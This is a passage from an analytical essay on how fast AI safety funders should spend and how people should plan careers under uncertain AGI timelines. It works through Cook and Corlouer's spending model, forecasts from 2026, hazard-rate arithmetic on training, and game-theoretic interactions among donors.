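With an 8.5% return and *η* = 0.3, spending should grow by 5% a year when *f* is 5% and shrink by 5% a year when *f* is 12%.

The difficulty is that *f* depends on the rest of the schedule. The computer is given the funder's starting money, research and influence, and the conditions that must hold at the end. It adjusts a trial path until the path satisfies the equations at every moment and matches both the starting amounts and the end conditions. The resulting schedule may still be one that no small change improves, even though a very different one would be better. Cook and Corlouer searched further to avoid this, but could not guarantee that they had found the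 best schedule.

### How much to spend

The table shows the best average spending rate from 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital. The figures in brackets show how much the best schedule raises *U* compared with spending 2% a year on research and 2% on influence forever.

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
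| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 8% (+6%) | 5% (+2%) |

The spending rates are approximate, and the write-up is not entirely consistent about the hard cases. Elsewhere it gives 6% for the 2040 median and either 6.5% or 9% for 2050. In most cases about half the money goes to research and half to influence, though spending on influence falls faster after 2030 as competition makes it less effective.

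A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is close and slower spending if it is far off. The S-curve probably explains this. When the median AGI date is 2030, the community can get near the steep part of the curve in time only by spending quickly. When it is 2040 or later, savings have time to grow and fund more spending later.

The gains over spending 4% a year are relative increases in *U*, and they are fairly modest outside the 2030 cases. Cook and Corlouer calculate that a funder starting with $4 billion achieves a *U* of 0.32. Halving the starting budget lowers this to 0.22, and multiplying it by ten raises it to 0.67. A 15% improvement from better timing is therefore worth about as much as a third more money. The best schedule also beats spending only the investment returns, usually by 5–15%.

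Richer funders should spend a larger share of their capital because they can reach the steep part of the curve quickly. Poorer funders do better to save first. Under the simpler Ramsey rule, the share is the same however much capital a funder has.

Cook and Corlouer also varied one input at a time. A higher discount rate or more slowly diminishing returns led to faster spending. Slower capital growth led to slower spending, though the funder still had to spend faster than its capital grew.

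They were surprised that spending should be faster both when research gets cheaper as it accumulates (*α* = 0.5) and when it gets more expensive (*α* = −0.5). Part of the reason may be that changing *α* also changes how much research today's spending buys. For a field with 25 units of research, *α* = 0.5 multiplies the yield of this year's spending by five, and *α* = −0.5 divides it by five. The test therefore provides little evidence about serial research on its own. Unlike Soares's 25-year chains, a negative *α* also doesn't set a minimum time for research, since a large enough budget can always speed the work up.

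All of these results rely on fixed values for uncertain inputs. In November 2022, Cook added a simulation that drew most of those inputs at random from ranges. In this simulation, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before and 6% after. These figures come from few samples, but they are probably a better guide for a funder who doesn't know how hard the problem is. They are still higher than the 1–3% that funders were spending, but much closer to it than the 12% result for medium difficulty and a 2040 median.

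### Wagers on late or early arrival

A funder who expects AGI soon might still save, reasoning that the cause is nearly hopeless if AGI comes soon and that money can do more if AGI comes late. Cook and Corlouer call this a wager on long timelines and find that it is rarely the best plan. For it to be best, the chance of success has to be very low now but rise steeply at a level of preparedness that the community can reach within a few decades. The discount rate also has to be low, and influence has to either stay affordable or not matter much.

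Their example has a median AGI arrival date of 2030, a 0.5% discount rate and a 0.1% chance of success in 2022. With *l* = 0.1, the community needs 69 more units of preparedness for a 50% chance, and a unit at that point is worth 250 times as much as one in 2022. Even a 10% chance that AGI would come late enough for savings to pay for that much preparedness would make planning for that case worthwhile. But if the community will stay on the flat lower part of the curve whatever it spends this century, saving for a big push is pointless and steadier spending is better.

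The opposite bet is to spend quickly even though AGI will probably come late. It makes sense when research is a poor substitute for influence and influence either fades quickly or soon becomes expensive. In Cook and Corlouer's example, the median date for AGI is 2050, the difficulty is medium and *ρ* is close to zero. If AGI comes late, the funder will have plenty of research but won't be able to buy enough influence to use it, so preparedness will stay low. The funder can make the most difference if AGI arrives while influence bought today is still effective.

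This second wager depends heavily on Cook's guesses about competition, and the formula for *c* makes that competition more severe than the guesses suggest. It also assumes that influence bought early fades at 25% a year whatever form it takes. Influence from a law that stays in force for decades would fade much more slowly than influence from a friendship with an executive who may change jobs, so paying for the law early would not require betting on early AGI.

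Funders can also lose a lot by planning confidently for the wrong date. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares a forecast with a median of 2027 with one of 2039. At medium difficulty, a funder who is almost certain of the later forecast, then becomes convinced of the earlier one and changes the schedule to match, gains about 35–40% in *U*. Changing in the other direction gains about 20%, so spending too slowly for early AGI reduces *U* more than spending too fast for late AGI.

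Small changes of opinion matter much less. A funder who goes from 40% to 60% confidence in the early forecast gains very little by changing their spending schedule. Cook also noted that funders were spending less than even the later forecast justified, so funders who disagreed about the date could still agree to spend more.

### A fire alarm before AGI

Cook and Corlouer's main results assume that AGI arrives without warning. They also considered a "fire alarm", an event after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will come and has time for last-minute spending. To estimate how much time the funder might have, Cook imagined a leading company that has built AGI but holds it back for safety reasons while a less careful rival catches up. He guessed half a year, with a range from one month to two years.

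He expected the funder to be able to spend only about 10% of the remaining money in that time, because some of it might be tied up in investments, transactions take time, and the funder might doubt that the alarm was real. Research spending would also achieve little, because only a few people inside the company would have the necessary access. Influence might be easier to gain, since frightened decision-makers would look for people they trusted.

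An alarm that let the funder spend 10% of the money over six months raised *U* by 36%, and one that allowed 20% over a year raised it by 56%. Both also made it optimal to spend faster *before* the alarm, even though a chance to spend later might seem like a reason to save.

Cook and Corlouer suggest that an alarm has a similar effect to having more money at the start. Last-minute spending will move the community further up the S-curve, so each unit of earlier preparation is worth more. Earlier preparation also makes last-minute work more productive. They assume that doubling the existing stock of research makes last-minute research 23% more productive, and that the same is true of influence.

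But this result is not reliable. In a comment on the version posted on the EA Forum, Phil Trammell pointed out that the value of spending after the alarm, compared with spending before it, depends on the unit used for money. Cook represents poor returns after the alarm by lowering *η* for research from 0.3 to 0.05. Suppose the funder spends at a rate of $400 million a year:

| Unit of money | Yearly research before the alarm | Yearly research after the alarm | After divided by before |
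|---|---|---|---|
| Millions of dollars | 400^0.3 = 6.03 | 400^0.05 = 1.35 | 0.22 |
| Billions of dollars | 0.4^0.3 = 0.76 | 0.4^0.05 = 0.96 | 1.26 |

Both rows have the same amount of money, but the alarm makes research less productive in one and more productive in the other. Cook replied that the main results assume no alarm, and that counting in millions avoids the reversal. He suggested keeping the same *η* and multiplying the result by a constant instead, which would solve the problem. He later said he had not computed the results with a corrected version.

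Even the direction of the effect is therefore in doubt. Cook wrote that if there will be many good ways to spend money after an alarm, the main results probably overstate how fast to spend before it. His random simulation allowed last-minute spending, and he expected the best spending rates to be higher without it. Both remarks suggest an effect in the opposite direction from the original finding.

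### The model with capacity in place of money

Because trained researchers and finished research are part of the same stock, the main model cannot show when to switch from building capacity to direct work. A second model in the appendix can. Here the funder or movement has a stock of capacity, *K*, made up of things that grow, such as skills, people, trust and money. It can use up capacity at a rate *x* to produce direct work, *C*, such as adding safety features to current systems or asking a policymaker for a favour:

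d*K*/d*t* = *r*(*t*) × *K* − *x*

d*C*/d*t* = *c*(*t*) × *x*^*η* + *λC*

Capacity grows by 40% a year at first and by 20% a year later. Direct work goes out of date quickly. With *λ* = −0.5, 61% of it is still useful after one year and 37% after two. The chance of success again follows an S-curve, but it depends only on *C*.

Cook and Corlouer call using up capacity "crunching". For median AGI arrival dates of 2040 and 2050, the best plan crunches at most about 3% of capacity a year at first. For 2030, it crunches 5–10%. These rates are much lower than in the main model because capacity grows so fast and direct work fades so quickly. The result supports Ord's advice to build capacity first, even for people who expected AGI within a decade.

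In every case, crunching peaks after the most likely year for AGI, which one commenter thought might be a reason to reject the model. This is less strange given that Cook and Corlouer use log-normal distributions, whose most likely year comes well before the median. For the forecast with a median of 2040 and a 75% chance by 2060, the most likely year is around 2027. Most of the probability still lies after then, and a movement that grows by 20–40% a year has good reason to wait.

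Two of the model's assumptions favour waiting. One is that capacity can grow without limit, as in Dickens's version with labour. The other is that direct work uses up capacity, although in reality it often builds skill and reputation.

### Limits of the model

The main model has around 40 inputs that users can change. Cook said he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each of his guesses, "sometimes no more", and he and Corlouer published the program so that others could enter their own guesses. They thought the model's biggest weakness was leaving out research by people the funder doesn't pay, such as most university researchers. They argued that the funder can ignore this research if there is little of it, and that the funder's own schedule doesn't matter if there is a lot.

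The cases in between may matter most. Outside research can move the community from the flat part of the S-curve to the steep part, where the funder's own contribution is worth more. It can also move the community past the steep part, where extra work adds little. A funder who expects a lot of outside research therefore needs to estimate how far it will move the community before deciding whether to speed up or slow down.

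The model also assumes that spending cannot delay AGI. Cook and Corlouer thought funders had little power to delay it if it was close, but more if it was further away. If a law could postpone AGI by several years, influence would be worth more than in the model, and so would the research done in those years. Cook and Corlouer also treat AI progress and safety research as independent, although better AI could speed up safety research, and safety spending could draw attention to AI and speed up its development.

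The model assumes that returns to spending keep the same form throughout, but grantmakers may have few good projects to fund today and more later, especially if they pay for new organisations now. It also assumes that extra spending never does harm. A commenter worried that funding much weaker projects would give effective altruism a reputation for wasting money. If so, it might be best to raise spending gradually, even if a sudden jump is optimal in the model.

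Trammell's broader criticism was that the model assumes a single funder. He thought the approach was largely right for someone who could allocate the entire AI safety budget. A funder who controls only part of it also has to consider how the others will respond, which turns the problem into a game and makes a detailed model very hard to solve. Cook agreed this was a fair point. The project began as work on preventing AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, a field with essentially one large funder. He still thought the simplification was good enough for AI risk in general, because the funders share a goal. Trammell also thought the model's mistakes were large enough to make its numerical conclusions unreliable, and advised people to use it as a starting point and check every detail.

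### Inputs that have changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer estimated that people connected with effective altruism had $32.3 billion, including Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion. His fortune disappeared when FTX collapsed the month after they published, which left $15.3 billion. They had assumed that roughly 15% of the total, or $4.8 billion, was for AI risk, and they used $4 billion in their model. After the collapse, the same share came to $2.3 billion.

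The 20% growth rate also depended on him. They had calculated it from a rise from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022. Without his money, the rise is to $15.3 billion, or only about 6% a year. In their tests, less money and slower growth both lower the best spending rate. Some of the apparent underspending also disappears, because part of the unspent money turned out not to exist.

Shorter timelines, by contrast, favor faster spending. The forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2040 for AGI in October 2022, and forecasters such as Lifland and colleagues now expect it much sooner. For a problem of medium difficulty, moving the median from 2040 to 2030 raises the best spending rate from 12% to 30%. When Cook and Corlouer wrote, 2030 was about eight years away, and now it is about four. A funder whose median is still 2030 should probably spend even faster than the rates in their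 2030 cases, unless the problem is so hard that success is realistic only if AGI arrives late.

The supply of money has also changed again. In the model, wealth grows smoothly in proportion to what the funder already has. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) describes a scenario, not a forecast, in which yearly funding for AI safety jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation can turn their shares into cash, and then stays level until 2035. The Next Web notes that gifts from founders, employees and the companies themselves all depend on the same few businesses.

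Cook and Corlouer tried adding a stream of new donors and doubted that it would change their advice much, but a jump of this size is a harder test of that view. Chuzeville estimates that the field could make good use of only $0.92 billion in 2028, and that about $20 billion would go unused by the end of 2032. Spending money before 2028 on training grantmakers and starting organisations would then be especially valuable, because the field could use more of the new money when it came. But if AGI arrives before 2028, most of that money will come too late, and existing funders will have only what they hold now.

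## Planning when the arrival date is unknown

In Cook and Corlouer's model, the best spending rate can more than double if the median date for AGI moves from 2040 to 2030, and well-informed forecasters disagree by about a decade. People choosing careers have the same difficulty, since four years of training can be very worthwhile under one forecast and a waste of time under another.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

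*Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, gives Ord's forecast and one by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, which describes an intelligence explosion in 2027. In November, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published much shorter timelines. These forecasts refer to different thresholds.

| Forecast | Threshold | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% chance of arrival between 3 and 100 years from then |
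| Kokotajlo, as Ord reported in March 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Most likely year 2028; median 2030; 80% chance of arrival between 2027 and some date after 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers so good that a company would rather have them and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI | Likely in 2027 |
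| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Ord chose his threshold because most plans need to produce results before the world changes that much. AI could pass the other thresholds somewhat earlier.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts had moved gradually for most of the year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The team made only a slight further change in August (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

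Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

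The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doesn't go as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. The November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If someone thinks AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent this, they should plan on a 40% chance overall.

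Recent experience suggests giving early dates more weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Experienced forecasters of world events predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts predicted somewhat slower progress, and company leaders predicted slightly faster progress. What company leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. However, this record is short, and nobody can yet check forecasts for years as distant as 2045.

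### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks most people should have broad timelines, with substantial probability on dates many years apart, rather than short or long ones. Experts who know the evidence well still disagree, so anyone confident in a narrow range must assume that many equally informed people are wrong. Most of these experts also have broad timelines themselves. In March, Kokotajlo gave AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Planning only for the most likely term would mean ignoring 65% of the probability.

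The November update is evidence against Ord's dates but supports his advice. A team that had spent years on the question saw evidence to which its own model had assigned a very low probability, which suggests that its earlier distributions were too narrow.

A planner can build a broad distribution by averaging several forecasts. Suppose she trusts two forecasters equally. One gives transformative AI a 5% chance of arriving before 2028, and the other gives it 50%. The average is about 28%. If 2028 begins without transformative AI, she should lower the second forecaster's weight from 50% to 34%. Her hazard rate for later years will then fall, which makes long projects more attractive in 2028 than they are today.

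Ord warns against two mistakes in responding to uncertainty. A government minister who hears that many dates are credible may pick the most convenient one. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other mistake is to wait for the uncertainty to resolve, which will probably happen only when it is too late for anything but a crude response.

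He also describes how different the world could be if AI arrives in 2035. Other companies might lead the field after a financial crash, China might make its own advanced chips, and unemployment might have changed what voters want from regulation. A plan that depends on today's executives or officials is worth less if AI arrives late, while some ideas that are politically impossible now may become realistic. People who loudly predict disaster by a particular year may also be ignored afterwards. Working from shorter timelines, Mowshowitz similarly concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it has no fallback for a later date.

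### Dividing the work between early and late arrival

Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for that case. He thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little. People who already work on AI risk may hedge too much, though he admits it is hard to know what they are all working on.

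The right amount can be calculated if returns are logarithmic and each kind of work helps only in its own case. Let *p* be the probability of a case and *w* the value of doubling the work on it if that case comes true. The best share of work for early arrival is then

*p*(early) × *w*(early) / [*p*(early) × *w*(early) + *p*(late) × *w*(late)]

Suppose early arrival has a 30% chance, and doubling the relevant preparation would be twice as valuable if arrival is early as if it is late. Then 46% of the work should go to preparing for early arrival. If the field already puts 60% there, an extra person would do 1.75 times as much good by preparing for late arrival, which fits Ord's suspicion. But if the chance of early arrival rises to 50%, the best share becomes 67%, and the same person should prepare for early arrival. Ord's advice to the AI safety community in March 2026 therefore depends heavily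 on how far one accepts the November forecasts.

The formula applies to a whole field. One person adds too little to the field to change the returns much, so she can put all her time into whichever case the field neglects, early or late arrival. This may leave her with a high chance of preparing for the wrong date, but Wiblin lists choosing a plan to minimise regret instead of maximising impact among the common mistakes people make about timelines.

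### Projects that take five years or more

Ord forecasts a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect loses only a fifth of its expected value. The same reasoning applies to founding an organisation, doing basic research or rising through a government department. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI comes first. A person's best option is often several times better than the second best, so it can lose a lot of its value and still be the best.

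Ord acknowledges that AI safety and governance are more neglected today than they will be later, which makes direct work more valuable now. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance of being too late. *Does most of your impact come from what you do soon* estimates that the number of AI safety researchers has grown 28% a year since 2000. If the total amount of work grows that fast and has logarithmic returns, a five-year delay divides the value of a piece of work by 3.4, in addition to the fifth lost because AI may come first. To be equally valuable, a five-year project would have to achieve about 4.3 times as much as direct work today. If the field's growth slowed to 10% a year, it would need to achieve only twice as much.

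This is a much harder test than losing a fifth. A project that grows as much as Giving What We Can did may pass it, but an ordinary textbook or a routine promotion probably wouldn't.

### Leverage and the value of the future

Some people argue for concentrating on very early arrival because the work is more neglected and the danger of an AI takeover is greater. In January 2026, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill of Forethought argued that this leaves out how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover. The value of preparing for a given date is its probability times its leverage, and for work against takeover

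leverage = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Some work, such as preventing a coup by people who control powerful AI, improves the future only if AI itself doesn't take over. The leverage of such work is the improvement multiplied by the chance that AI doesn't take over.

Taylor and MacAskill compared futures in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They assumed that nearly all the expected value comes from the chance of an almost ideal future. Each of them estimated the probabilities of four conditions, assuming for each one that there is no AI takeover and that the earlier conditions hold, and then multiplied the four probabilities.

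| Condition | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling almost everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good starting values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| These people reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
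| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Futures with automation in 2035 come out 1.29 times as valuable as those with automation in 2027 on Taylor's estimates, and 1.54 times on MacAskill's. Both also rate 2035 well above 2045. (The note gives Taylor's product for 2045 as 0.14, but her four figures multiply to 0.16. This lowers her ratio of 2035 to 2045 from 1.93 to about 1.75.)

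Taylor's reasoning about the first condition shows why the middle date does best. She considers which country might gain a lead too large for anyone to challenge. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of such a lead and, if it gets one, a 22% chance of a coup or similar seizure of power, which adds 19 percentage points of risk. She gives China a 10% chance of the lead and, if it gets one, a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power, which adds 5 points. For 2035, slower progress and better preparation cut the American contribution to 5.5 points, but China's rises to 15. For 2045, China's contribution is 25 points.

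Taylor and MacAskill say that concentration of power is the main reason early futures score badly. But in their figures, the first condition makes 2035 only 5–8% better than 2027. Most of the difference comes from the last two conditions, although less extreme forms of power concentration also affect the third. Taylor calls her numbers for these two conditions "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the last one. Without the last condition, the ratios fall to 1.19 and 1.30.

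They acknowledge these weaknesses. They had first expected the latest futures to be the most valuable, and they write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the earliest ones highest. They think the general point about including the value of the future matters more than the estimates.

Even taken at face value, the ratios are small compared with disagreements about the probability of each date. If arrival is equally likely in 2027 and 2035, someone working against takeover should prepare for 2027 if her work would reduce the risk at least 1.29 to 1.54 times as much in that case as it would for 2035. That threshold falls to 0.65 to 0.77 times if 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, and rises to 2.6 to 3.1 times if it is half as likely.

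Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well achieve 1.5 times as much in the 2027 case, because skilled people would be the scarcest resource. METR's situation supports this. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Todd for 80,000 Hours, METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough staff to do one or two every three months. At that rate, finishing the list would take roughly four to eight years.

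For funders, they favour dates closer to 2035, partly because slower progress would leave more time to pay for AI labour. They tentatively recommend dates like 2045 for people trying to improve a future without takeover, because the chance of avoiding takeover is higher by then. The case for such a late date is weaker if today's safety community loses influence over AI development, which they expect. Members of that community now work at or with the leading companies, but might have little access to a government project or to companies in China.

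The value of some activities depends on when AI arrives. Taylor and MacAskill suggest that reaching out to school students or supporting candidates for junior political office makes more sense if AI arrives in 2035 or later. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most useful if it arrives by 2027.

### Whether to train first or start now

A person choosing between training and immediate work can use the hazard rate to compare them. Suppose she could start today and produce 1 unit of useful work a year until transformative AI arrives. With a constant hazard rate *h*, the expected wait is 1/*h* years, so she can expect to produce 1/*h* units.

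If she instead trains for *d* years, produces nothing during that time and then works *m* times as productively, her expected output is

*m* × e^(−*hd*) / *h*

The factor e^(−*hd*) is the chance that AI has not arrived when she finishes. Training is therefore better if

*m* > e^(*hd*)

The table shows the factor by which training has to raise her productivity. A hazard rate of 4.5% a year matches Ord's one in five chance within five years. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance before 2028 would correspond to about 38–92% a year if the hazard rate stayed constant.

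| Length of training | *h* = 4.5% | *h* = 10% | *h* = 35% | *h* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.25 |
| 1 year | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.42 | 2.5 |
| 4 years | 1.20 | 1.49 | 4.1 | 37 |
| 6 years | 1.31 | 1.82 | 8.2 | 221 |

(Here *h* is a continuous rate. If 35% is instead the chance of arrival in each calendar year, four years of training must multiply her output by 5.6.)

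The forecast hardly matters when deciding whether to take a three-month course, but it determines whether most doctorates are worthwhile. If four years of training would double a researcher's output, training and starting work immediately are equally good at a hazard rate of about 17% a year.

Someone with broad timelines should calculate her expected output under each possible hazard rate and then average the results, rather than put an average rate into the formula. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 10% or 35%. At the average rate of 22.5%, four years of training would have to multiply her output by 2.5 to be worthwhile. Averaging the outputs instead lowers the required multiple to 1.7. The low-rate case counts for more because she would have many more years to use her training.

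Training has to achieve much more if the field fills up quickly. With logarithmic returns and total work growing by 28% a year, the required multiple in the same example rises from 1.7 to 5.2. At a known hazard rate of 10%, it rises from 1.5 to 4.0, which is about the multiple needed at a hazard rate of 35% without crowding. So a student who doubts that AI is close can still have a good reason to start early.

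The formula also leaves out the work people do while they train. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* calls it "badly wrong" to treat a doctorate as a pure delay, because students already do research. If a student produces half as much as she would in a job, the multiple for four years at 35% falls from 4.1 to 2.5. The multiple falls further if she would leave early once AI looked close.

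But people also learn in jobs. If four years of work without formal training would double her productivity, the doctorate has to make her about 2.5 times as productive as she is now when the hazard rate is 10%, and about 5 times when it is 35%. These numbers depend on supervision, the research group and whether her intended job requires a doctorate, so two students with identical forecasts can reasonably make different choices.

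### How this compares with career advice

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd uses three scenarios instead of a hazard rate. AI companies could automate AI research within a couple of years, with AGI following around 2028 to 2030. Limits on computing could delay automated research until the early 2030s, or progress could stall for decades. Based on these scenarios, he advises most students to aim for a later date than established professionals should.

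Todd gives the example of someone who becomes 10 to 100 times as useful after ten years in government. At a hazard rate of 10%, the simple test requires a multiple of only 2.7, so the whole range passes. At 35%, the required multiple is 33, so only the upper part of the range passes. If crowding also matters, the required multiple is 32 even at a hazard rate of 10%. Todd's advice is therefore sound for students who expect to gain unusual influence or who think others will continue to neglect their area, but it is much less persuasive for a student who would end up with ordinary seniority in a crowded field.

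Advice for short timelines favours shorter training. Qureshi summarises Todd's plan for moving into AI risk work within months. It starts with essential reading and an introductory course, after which people choose between organisational work, communications or policy, and technical research. They then ask potential employers what would make them a strong candidate in three months, and complete a project they can show. At a hazard rate of 35%, three months of preparation needs to raise later output by only 9% to be worthwhile. For many people with relevant experience, that makes preparing an easy choice whatever they think about AI's arrival date.

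*Policy career planning in the age of imminent* says a six-year doctorate before doing anything useful is defensible in normal times but "seems insane" if the next one to four years are critical. Similarly, the required multiple in the table rises from 1.8 at a 10% hazard rate to 8.2 at 35%. The post also says many policy problems are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start. In some narrow areas, a newcomer can read almost everything in a few months.

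People can quickly become useful in work that does more good if timelines are long. *Does most of your impact come from what you do soon* gives the example of organising undergraduates. An organiser can start doing this well within a year, but most of the benefit comes after the students graduate. Few of the students will have had time to contribute if AI arrives in 2028, but if it arrives in 2038, the organiser will have gained from starting early, while the field was still small.

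## How other funders change the best time to spend

Starting while a field is small matters for donors as well as organisers, because the value of a gift depends on how much others give at the same time. The spending rules of Ramsey, Dickens, and Cook and Corlouer are for a funder who controls all the money, and a donor who controls a small part of it should often follow a quite different rule.

Suppose donors have two equally important years in which to fund AI safety, and the good done each year is logarithmic in that year's total spending. Ignoring investment returns, donors as a group should spend half their money each year. But suppose other donors plan to spend $800 million this year and only $200 million next year. An extra dollar will do four times as much good next year, so a donor with $10 million should save all of it until then. A donor with $600 million should do the same, since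 that would bring next year's total to $800 million too.

In his 2020 interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell similarly called giving a fixed percentage of income every year "almost certainly wrong" for anyone whose gifts add to the total. If other funders are spending too slowly, such a donor should give as much as possible now and catch up on retirement savings later, but if they are spending too fast, the donor should save.

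### A game between patient and impatient funders

So far the other funders have ignored what the donor does, but in practice they may respond. Suppose they have $1 billion and want four-fifths of all the money, including hers, spent this year. If she saves $100 million for next year, they will spend $880 million now and leave $120 million. If she gives her $100 million now, they will spend $780 million now and leave $220 million. Either way, $880 million is spent this year and $220 million is left for next year, so her timing has no effect.

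In 2020, Trammell thought this was the likely result for most of the podcast's listeners, because Coefficient Giving would offset their choices by spending, on average, a dollar more for each dollar they saved.

Her timing begins to matter once she has more than $250 million. If she saves all of it for next year, the others spend their whole billion this year, but that is still less than four-fifths of the combined money.

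Trammell finds the same split in the simplest versions of his 2021 model, where funders with different discount rates support one public good over an unlimited period. The patient funder gives nothing early on, and the impatient funder gives nothing later. If both fix their schedules at the start and returns are logarithmic, the impatient funder's money runs out after

*T* = ln[1 + (*d*₁/*d*₂) × (*M*₁/*M*₂)] / *d*₁

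years. Here *d*₁ and *M*₁ are the impatient funder's discount rate and starting capital, and *d*₂ and *M*₂ are the patient funder's. The investment return drops out because both funds earn it. The table uses discount rates of 5% and 1%.

| Impatient funder's capital, relative to the patient funder's | Years until the patient funder starts giving | Good done by a dollar saved until then, relative to a dollar given now |
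|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 8 | 1.4 |
| Equal | 36 | 4.2 |
| 10 times | 79 | 23 |
| 100 times | 124 | 144 |

The last column uses the patient funder's own discount rate. From her point of view, spending falls further below the right level every year, so the value of a saved dollar rises by 4% a year until she starts giving. This lasts longer if her share of the money is smaller. Trammell likewise finds that the gain from acting patiently, compared with having to use a higher discount rate, typically grows without limit as the patient funder's share of the initial budget approaches zero.

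The impatient funder gains from going first. If he were the only funder and had $100 million, he would start by giving $5 million a year. If a patient funder also has $100 million, the impatient funder can start at $6 million a year, because he knows she will pay for the later years. She would have preferred that they start at a combined $2 million a year.

A patient donor can try to delay less patient donors' spending by paying them to wait. In an interview, Trammell suggested promising to match whatever other donors spend on the cause in 20 years. His 2020 paper, *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, finds that a patient donor often does best to invest everything until she can afford subsidies large enough to produce the spending schedule she wants. Such promises are of little use for AI risk if AI may arrive before the matching starts.

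Funders who care equally about the future can be in the same game because they disagree about AI. If one funder uses a discount rate of 20% because he expects AI soon, and another with the same wealth uses 5%, the
second should wait eight years before spending. If the first funder's whole discount rate reflects AI's arrival, he thinks there is only a 20% chance that the second's money will ever be useful.

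*Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* describes a trade that could benefit both Bob, who wants to save, and Alice, who wants to spend now. Bob gives his yearly donations to Alice's favourite causes for an agreed number of years. After that, Alice gives hers to whatever Bob chooses. The trade works like a bet on AI timelines, which Bob loses if AI makes Alice's later donations worthless. The post also points out that a small donor has no reason to be more patient when a large funder shares their values and beliefs and is already spending at the best rate. Its author thought funders should spend faster, but would almost certainly have reversed that view if AGI were unlikely to arrive this century.

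### The money expected from AI companies

Funders in the game start with fixed amounts of capital, which run down as they spend. AI safety may instead have little money now and much more later.

The largest identifiable source is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI. It held about $130 billion in equity in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The $40.5 million was its largest outside commitment up to then, about 0.03% of the equity. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. The Foundation had already committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience" (helping society withstand problems caused by AI), a commitment that would take 25 years to fulfil at $1 billion a year.

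Estimates of what individual shareholders will give are much less certain. Employees usually can't sell their shares until some months after their company lists on the stock market. In Manifund's example, $100 billion a year is waiting to become available for philanthropy in general. In Chuzeville's scenario, yearly funding for AI safety specifically grows about 17-fold in 2028, from $0.41 billion in 2027.

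### Manifund's argument about shares of funding

Manifund argues that philanthropic money will grow faster than investments in AI, so a donor should give before the new money arrives. In its example, a donor can give $1 billion this year, which would be half of all philanthropic funding, or keep it in AI shares until it grows to $10 billion. Other donors are waiting to give $100 billion a year, and their money is also in AI shares, so it grows to $1 trillion a year. If she waits, her share of the funding falls from half to about 1%.

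The tenfold return doesn't affect this result because it multiplies her money and everyone else's. Her share would be about 1% even if AI shares did not rise at all. To gain by waiting, she would have to earn much more than the other donors, not just more than the ordinary stock market.

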